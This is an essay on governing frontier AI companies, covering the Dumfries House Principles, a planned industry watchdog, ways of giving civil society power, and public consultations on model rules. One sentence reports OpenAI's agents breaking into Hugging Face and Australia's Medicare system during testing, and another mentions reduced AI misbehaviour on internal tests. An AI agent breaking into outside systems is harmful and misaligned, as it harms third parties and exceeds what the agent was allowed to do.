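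The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the text of the principles "evolved" through confidential discussions that the charity facilitated. It names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* says Ditchley drafted the principles, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft them. These accounts are compatible if Ditchley wrote the text and the companies proposed changes.

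Reports disagree about whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Adnkronos' *Re Carlo riunisce le big tech* uses an Italian verb that can mean "sign" or "endorse". LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies "agreed on" the principles, while Freedom Bunker, a less established outlet, says none has formally signed. Ditchley published no list of signatories with its announcement. The companies most likely endorsed the text without signing it.

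With a list of signatories, the public would at least know which companies had promised to follow the principles. Signing would not have made the principles binding, since Ditchley did not intend them as a system of regulation.

Civil society took part, but its influence is hard to judge. D'Cruz (2026) writes for the King's Foundation, in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, that the September summit included civil society representatives, and Ditchley invited civil society contributors to the launch at Buckingham Palace. The King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". The talks were confidential, so outsiders can't find out who disagreed or who gave way.

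Privacy may have helped competitors speak frankly, but it also left gaps that a public draft would probably have exposed. One principle, quoted by The National, is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A consumer group would have asked who decides what is proportionate, and whether an injured person must sue the developer, the company that used its model, or both.

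Another principle is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Demis Hassabis similarly said at the launch that such questions could not be left to technologists alone. The companies could apply this principle to SAFA, the watchdog Google is helping to plan.

### What outside groups want, and what SAFA offers

SAFA has no publicly known role for civil society. 李 names the venture capitalist David Friedberg among the candidates for its senior posts, but mentions no seats for consumers, workers or other members of the public. Two of the possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, have worked at non-profits, but they would be there for their technical knowledge, not to represent anyone.

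Groups outside the industry have been asking for more than this for years. Before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, wrote to the British prime minister complaining that he had excluded the people most affected by AI. They wanted to take part as equals. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for legal rights, such as the rights to complain to authorities and to sue on behalf of many consumers at once. The EU eventually included versions of both in the AI Act.

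Safety researchers tend to focus more on who makes the final decision. Adnkronos reports that Stuart Russell, who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but said companies could not keep acting as if they alone decided what happens. It is unclear whether any of these groups has proposed a particular share of SAFA's board.

Civil society groups may soon have another opportunity in Britain. According to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies, to ratify a global AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027. Civil society groups have nearly a year to influence the agreement, provided governments publish a draft.

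### Five kinds of influence

"Consulting" civil society can mean almost anything, from reading its emails to letting it block a decision.

| Form | What outsiders can do | What they can't do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Criticise a draft | Make the authors change it | Written feedback on the EU Code |
| Advisory seat | See plans early and question staff | Stop a decision | The Forum's planned advisory board |
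| Vote | Change the result of a close decision | Win if the companies have a majority | FINRA's public governors |
| Veto | Block a decision by themselves | Get their own proposal adopted | The Forest Stewardship Council's chambers |
| Right of complaint | Force the watchdog to examine a problem and reply | Decide what it concludes | "Super-complaints" by British consumer groups |

FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, must have more public governors than industry governors on its board. Public governors cannot have material business ties to a broker. But they don't have to come from an investors' group, and the board itself appoints them, so someone can become a public governor without ever having represented the public.

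A bare majority of independent directors is also fragile. Suppose a watchdog has five directors from AI companies and six independent ones, and the companies want a rule that would be bad for everyone else. If each independent director has a 10% chance of siding with them, the companies have a 47% chance of getting the one extra vote they need. With eight independent directors, they would need two extra votes, and their chance would fall to 19%. These figures hold only if the independent directors decide separately, and the companies' chances would be higher if they chose those directors themselves.

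The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certifying forests and wood products, divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has, and those votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones. A motion needs a majority in every chamber to pass. A motion supported by 90% of the economic chamber, 80% of the environmental chamber and 40% of the social chamber would therefore fail, even with 70% of the total vote.

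But the companies in the economic chamber have the same veto and can use it to block a stricter rule. An AI watchdog with equal chambers would therefore let developers stop any new safeguard they disliked. A better design would give the public members a veto only over changes that weaken a rule, and let an ordinary majority strengthen one.

A right of complaint is useful even to groups that have no seat. In Britain, consumer bodies designated by the government can send the competition authority a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to be harming consumers. The authority must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. Citizens Advice, a charity, used this procedure in 2005 against payment protection insurance, which banks were selling to many customers who could never claim on it. The complaint led to a full investigation of the market. A similar right would let a hospital association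 or a union force SAFA to explain why it had not acted on a series of incidents.

These powers matter little if the watchdog itself has no power over companies. The Forum's founders praised the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had started in 2016. Its board had as many members from outside industry as from companies, but the companies could ignore the organisation. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it had found no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes.

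### The case for giving outsiders a say

People outside the companies bear much of the risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare system, and neither had any influence over how OpenAI ran its tests. Defenders of an industry body can reply that elected governments already represent the public. That is a good answer where a government supervises the watchdog, as the SEC supervises FINRA, but not for SAFA, which the companies plan to run without government oversight.

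Outsiders also know things that engineers don't. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how AIDS activists in the United States changed how researchers tested new drugs. Many trials excluded patients who were taking other medicines. The activists pointed out that desperate patients would join anyway and hide what they were taking, which would spoil the results. Researchers relaxed some of these rules, and activists later became voting members of committees that planned the trials. Consumer groups and unions may know about failures of AI systems that developers have no record of.

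Such knowledge mainly supports public comment and advisory seats, because a watchdog can learn from people without giving them votes. But officials can easily ignore advice that is expensive to follow, and the AIDS activists combined theirs with protests that officials could not ignore. Votes would also make these groups hard to ignore, with less need for protest.

A watchdog that sets limits on public risk should have some public authority for its decisions. But campaigners are usually unelected, and running a charity gives someone no more right to govern than running an AI company does. Outside directors are more legitimate if the public can see how they were chosen and a legislature has approved the method.

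The argument I find most persuasive is that outsiders make it harder for companies to capture the watchdog. 

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose pyramid of penalties guides many regulators, proposed giving public interest groups three rights: access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with a company, and the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. A regulator that wanted to overlook a breach would then have to persuade a group with no reason to agree.

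The companies might also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for its place, so that it could be replaced if it became too friendly with the industry. SAFA could do this with fixed terms and an open contest for each public seat.

### The case against, and some partial remedies

Consultation takes time. The EU Code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out ten weeks late. The Dumfries House Principles took only about ten weeks in total, but they are ten general statements, whereas developers can use the Code to show that they obey the law. Some of the Code's delay would probably have happened without consultation, because the text was technical and difficult to finish. A watchdog that needs to act sooner could issue an emergency rule that expires after, say, 90 days unless the full board renews it.

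Security is a more serious objection. A watchdog will hold secret test questions, descriptions of working jailbreaks and perhaps instructions for making weapons, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. But nobody needs this material to decide who sits on the board, how auditors get paid or when a company must report an incident, so civil society can help with those decisions in public. For individual cases, the watchdog could give a few public members security clearance. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who works outside government, reads secret material and publishes reports on how the laws are working.

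Deciding who should represent civil society is harder. A group worried about engineered viruses may want the watchdog to spend its whole budget on catastrophic risks, while a union may care more about workplace surveillance, and an artists' association about copyright. If the companies could choose among these groups, they would be tempted to pick the one that asked for the least. The Forest Stewardship Council offers a partial solution. It groups its members into chambers by interest, and each chamber has its own share of the vote and chooses its own representatives. An AI watchdog could reserve separate seats for safety researchers, consumers, workers, and people in countries that use frontier models but don't build them.

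Many of these groups also depend on money from people with a stake in the outcome. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy pays for a large share of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. This doesn't show that the researchers he funds favour Anthropic, and excluding everyone with such a link would remove many of the people who understand the subject best. A watchdog could require groups to publish their main donors and bar their representatives from votes that directly affect any of those donors.

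Groups without rich donors have the opposite problem. They can't afford to send someone to months of technical meetings, which the companies have whole departments to handle. SAFA could pay for a small research staff that answers only to the public members, with a budget fixed several years in advance so that the companies couldn't cut it after a critical report.

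## Should companies consult the public on how AI systems behave?

AI companies should consult the public on how their models behave, especially where reasonable people disagree, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted groups of about 500 to 1,500 people, and some of these consultations led to small changes. But the companies chose the questions and were free to ignore the answers. Public opinion should count for much less on technical matters, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

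### Where companies decide how a model behaves

A company shapes a model's behaviour in several ways. Its choice of training data affects which languages and opinions the model is exposed to most often. Later, human raters or another AI model compare possible answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The company also writes down how it wants the model to behave. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. OpenAI uses its equivalent, the Model Spec, to guide training and testing. Finally, the company sets product policy on matters outside the model, such as who may use it and whether it remembers earlier conversations.

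A model's refusals depend mainly on the written rules and the training based on them. Its handling of contested questions also depends on the raters, whose opinions can influence which answers they prefer. The Model Spec ranks instructions by priority, with OpenAI's "platform-level" rules at the top and users' requests further down. Executives decide whether to build a product at all, and none of the exercises below gave participants that choice.

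Changing the written rules for an AI model doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will change. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. A company that consults people and then edits its rules therefore still has to show that the model behaves differently.

### How 1,002 Americans wrote rules for a model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on those rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

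A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match the sample by race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement.)

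The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they could not turn into a training rule, which left 275 statements. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because the model had no means of doing so. That statement was about what kind of product to build, and the exercise was limited to views about how a chatbot should answer.

Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

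*score* = *share of group A that agrees* × *share of group B that agrees*

If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has the support of about 72% of all participants but a score of only 0.36. The lowest score for an included statement was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. This formula is much stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

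Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This cut-off made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail, but the researchers did not choose it on democratic grounds.

Next, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow such rules. An AI model then uses the same rules to pick the better of two answers, and further training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

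The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities. The two models did equally well in general knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. It was also more willing to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

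Human raters found the models about equally helpful. They saw a small difference in how harmful the answers were, but the paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can be trained on rules written by ordinary people without becoming less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model followed those rules, because Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly. *C3AI (2025)* noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows each of its principles. The raters were paid workers recruited separately, so we don't know whether the people who wrote the rules would have liked the result. The researchers also did not specify how the model should handle conflicts between rules, which are often the hardest part of a moral question.

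In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from this research, respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. There is no public evidence that it used the rest of the public's constitution in a product.

### What OpenAI and Meta asked people

OpenAI first paid outside teams to design ways of consulting the public. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, that received $100,000 each. One team found policies that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans each supported, even on vaccine information. Other teams found that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. A team in the Philippines struggled to transcribe its discussions because speech-recognition software worked badly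 in the local languages. OpenAI then formed a team to collect public input, but did not name any resulting change to a model.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

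The 80% figure may overstate public support for the Spec. The study used an OpenAI model to determine what the Spec implied, and that model had been trained on human preference data. Its answers may therefore have matched participants' views partly because of that training.

OpenAI's staff and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, sometimes because of risks participants had not considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. It published the survey data but did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

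Meta's forums give people more time to think before they answer a survey. Participants read balanced briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs this process for Meta. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the first forum on the subject influenced the company's notices about AI use, its approach to chatbot memory and its decision to make its AI agents fairly neutral by default. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists findings but no resulting product changes.

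In November 2025, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes it as the first to cover the whole industry, but the companies it named did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks, but became more open to this if users had to approve each final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* mentions no product change. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

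### Anthropic's talks with religious thinkers

Anthropic consulted a very different group in late March 2026, when it met about 15 religious thinkers, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. An April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Those who attended in March understood that the aim was to refine Claude's constitution. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values* reports that one participant, Rabbi Mois Navon, submitted a 35-page critique in which he asked whose values Claude should have.

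The talks produced at least one experiment. In a session on how people form good character, scholars discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports markedly less misbehaviour on several internal tests, but the company had not worked out how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The account mentions no change to the constitution.

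OpenAI has also turned to religious groups. Both companies attended a round table called the "Faith-AI Covenant". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation were sceptical.

The table compares the main exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Method | Change the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Wrote rules and voted on them | One principle added to Claude 3's constitution |
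| OpenAI grants, 2023–2024 | Varied among ten teams | Tested ways to consult people | A new internal team |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers and gave reasons | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discussion, then a survey | AI notices, memory, a neutral default |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Discussion, then a survey | None named |
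| Meta and five other companies, 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | Discussion, then a survey | None named |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | Private meetings | An experimental tool |

### Approval without power

Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, described the weakness of public consultation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are attempts to manage people and do not count as participation. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because they let people hear and be heard, but nobody has to act on what they say. People gain real power only on the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

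Most of the exercises in the table are consultation. Anthropic's 2023 experiment gave participants more influence in one respect, because a formula turned their votes into training rules and the researchers tried not to edit them. But those rules applied only to an experimental model, and Anthropic decided which of them to use in the products it offered customers.

Mona Sloane and colleagues apply a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn of "participation-washing", in which a company cites its consultation as proof that its product is fair. Consultation doesn't change who owns the system or profits from it. They also point out that many people already take part in AI through poorly paid work. The raters in Anthropic's experiment, for example, earned at least California's minimum wage, then $15.50 an hour. Raters like them influence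 commercial models but have no say over the instructions they follow.

Some participants reject the charge. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist who attended the March meetings, told Scientific American that Anthropic was sincere and that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if it were not. But he also recalled that attendees were unsure what would happen to their advice. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, would rather judge companies by their actions and business incentives. Her test is better because sincere people can still reject advice that costs too much.

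None of the changes reported so far appears to have required a company to give up much. Participants in Meta's 2023 consultation overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. The finding may be accurate, but it supports a feature that Meta had commercial reasons to want. A more convincing case would be a company that dropped a profitable feature because the public objected.

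### Whose views count

OpenAI's survey required participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". If everyone had equal weight, people in India and China would make up more than a third of that average. Most American customers would probably reject the result, and so would many people in smaller countries.

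The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh worries about the opposite outcome, telling The Indian Express that American companies could export American values through their models in a kind of "tech colonialism". A company could reduce both problems by offering different defaults in different places, and Meta's participants in 2024 and 2025 preferred agents adapted to their culture. But this is also risky, since a country's dominant culture may treat some of its citizens badly.

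An average can also hide disagreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, used the criteria that participants in the 2025 survey had written for judging answers. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context or the drawbacks for women. The researchers published all the usable criteria and a short version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

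In a follow-up study, scores based on these criteria matched the crowd's average ranking of two answers about 75% of the time. They matched an individual's ranking only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company that trained its model to please the average participant would therefore often give individuals answers they liked less.

The scoring formula in Anthropic's experiment protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form a group of their own. A sample of 1,002 people would include about ten members of a minority that makes up 1% of the population. If all ten opposed a rule and everyone else supported it, the rule would still score about 0.98. Researchers could recruit extra people from small minorities that a rule is likely to affect, but they would have to know in advance which minorities those were.

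The formula also favours statements that almost everybody likes, such as that an AI should be respectful, and discards those that divide people, although a company most needs guidance on divisive questions. Lowering the cut-off would admit more divisive statements, but it would also make it easier for the larger group to get its way.

Some questions shouldn't depend on a vote. If most participants wanted a chatbot to help employers avoid hiring women, the company should still refuse. Laws against discrimination and human rights treaties can set minimum standards, and public consultation can decide what those standards leave open. OpenAI's participants judged this case well anyway. They were shown almost exactly that request and gave a negative rating to an answer that helped the employer.

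### How to give participants some power

Since 2019, German-speaking Belgium has had a system that makes public consultation harder to ignore. A permanent council of 24 citizens chooses subjects, and larger assemblies drawn by lot discuss them and make recommendations. The regional parliament must respond and give reasons if it rejects a recommendation. Paris has had a permanent assembly since 2021, which Claudia Chwalisz discusses in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

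An AI company could copy three parts of this arrangement. The most important is a duty to answer every recommendation within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days. If the company accepted a recommendation, it would publish the new rule and, later, test results showing whether the model followed it. If it refused, it would publish its reasons. The company could still reject every recommendation, but outsiders could see if it always rejected the expensive ones.

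The second is a standing panel that meets every few months, so its members can ask what became of their advice, which people who take part in a single survey can't do. The panel could also choose some of its own subjects, including whether the company should launch a particular product. Members would serve for only a year or two so that they didn't become too close to the company.

The third is pay, without which the panel would lose people who can't afford to miss work. Paying 150 members $250 a day for 12 days a year would cost $450,000, which a large developer could easily afford. An outside organisation should select and pay the members so that the company can't replace those who annoy it.

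Meta has taken a small step in this direction. It promised to share more about how it uses the forums' results, and the Stanford lab arranged calls to tell past participants about the findings, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. But Meta's pages on the 2024 and 2025 forums, updated in March 2026, still listed no resulting product changes. A company can also abandon a voluntary promise to respond as easily as one to pause. A legislature could require companies to respond but let them decide what the response should be.

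### Random samples and organised groups

A random sample of the public and organised civil society are good at different things. People in a random sample speak only for themselves, and most have no stake in a campaign. Together they can show what ordinary people would accept after some thought. People who join organised groups are less typical because they care unusually strongly about an issue, but these groups often know their subject in detail and can follow it for years.

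| Question | Better source of advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot give its own opinion on a disputed political question? | Random sample | It affects everybody, and campaigners have stronger views than most people |
| Must an agent ask before it spends a user's money? | Random sample, with advice from consumer groups | People can judge the inconvenience, and consumer groups know how frauds work |
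| How should a chatbot respond to hints of suicide? | Clinicians, charities and people with experience of suicidal thoughts | A mistake can kill, and most people have little relevant knowledge |
| Does a model treat speakers of a small language badly? | Organisations of those speakers | A general sample would contain few of them or none |
| Should a company sell an AI companion for children? | Both, with the final limits set by law | It involves social values as well as specialised knowledge of harm to children |

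Companies can also involve organised groups in public consultations. Before the 2025 forum on AI agents, non-profits including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of the reviewers also answered participants' questions. This limited the company's control over the information participants received without letting the non-profits decide the outcome. A company could also ask organised groups to suggest questions for the public, because they are more likely than its own staff to raise embarrassing ones.

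Anthropic should treat its meetings with religious leaders as expert advice, not as evidence of what the public wants. A 35-page critique can examine a moral problem far more deeply than a survey answer, but its author can't speak for all Jews, let alone for people without a religion. An anthropologist quoted by Fortune also warned that using religion to guide AI can favour some traditions and distort others.

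A company is also unlikely to ask the public whether it should build its main product. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* proposes, among other things, an independent global assembly. Such an assembly could raise the question, but it would need government support to affect the outcome.

### Should the public help set safety thresholds?

The public should not decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. A random sample of people can't judge whether an answer about viruses contains the step a terrorist was missing, and showing them enough detail to judge it would be unsafe. OpenAI noted that its participants judged each answer in isolation, without considering its wider effects on society. OpenAI is also less willing to change its platform-level rules in response to public input than its lower-ranked rules, which is the right policy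 for rules that prevent catastrophic harm.

Organised groups can contribute more if they have relevant expertise. A biosecurity non-profit may know more about dangerous pathogens than the company does, and a hospital association can explain how quickly its members could respond to an outbreak. A consumer group or a church lacks this expertise, so its support for a test shouldn't make anyone trust the result more.

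The public can help more with deciding how much danger to accept for a model's benefits. Suppose experts estimated that a safeguard would prevent one death a year but stop the model from answering 50,000 legitimate medical questions. A panel of citizens could reasonably discuss whether the safeguard was worthwhile, with patients' groups and security specialists explaining each side.

For the most serious risks, experts can't yet provide reliable numbers of this kind, and a panel given invented ones might approve a risk it didn't understand. The panel could still say how cautious the company should be when the evidence is poor and who should bear the harm from delay. Its members would also be deciding for people who never use the model but could die in an accident or attack. An elected legislature should therefore set the final limit on these risks. It can take the panel's advice and make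 the limit binding on every developer.
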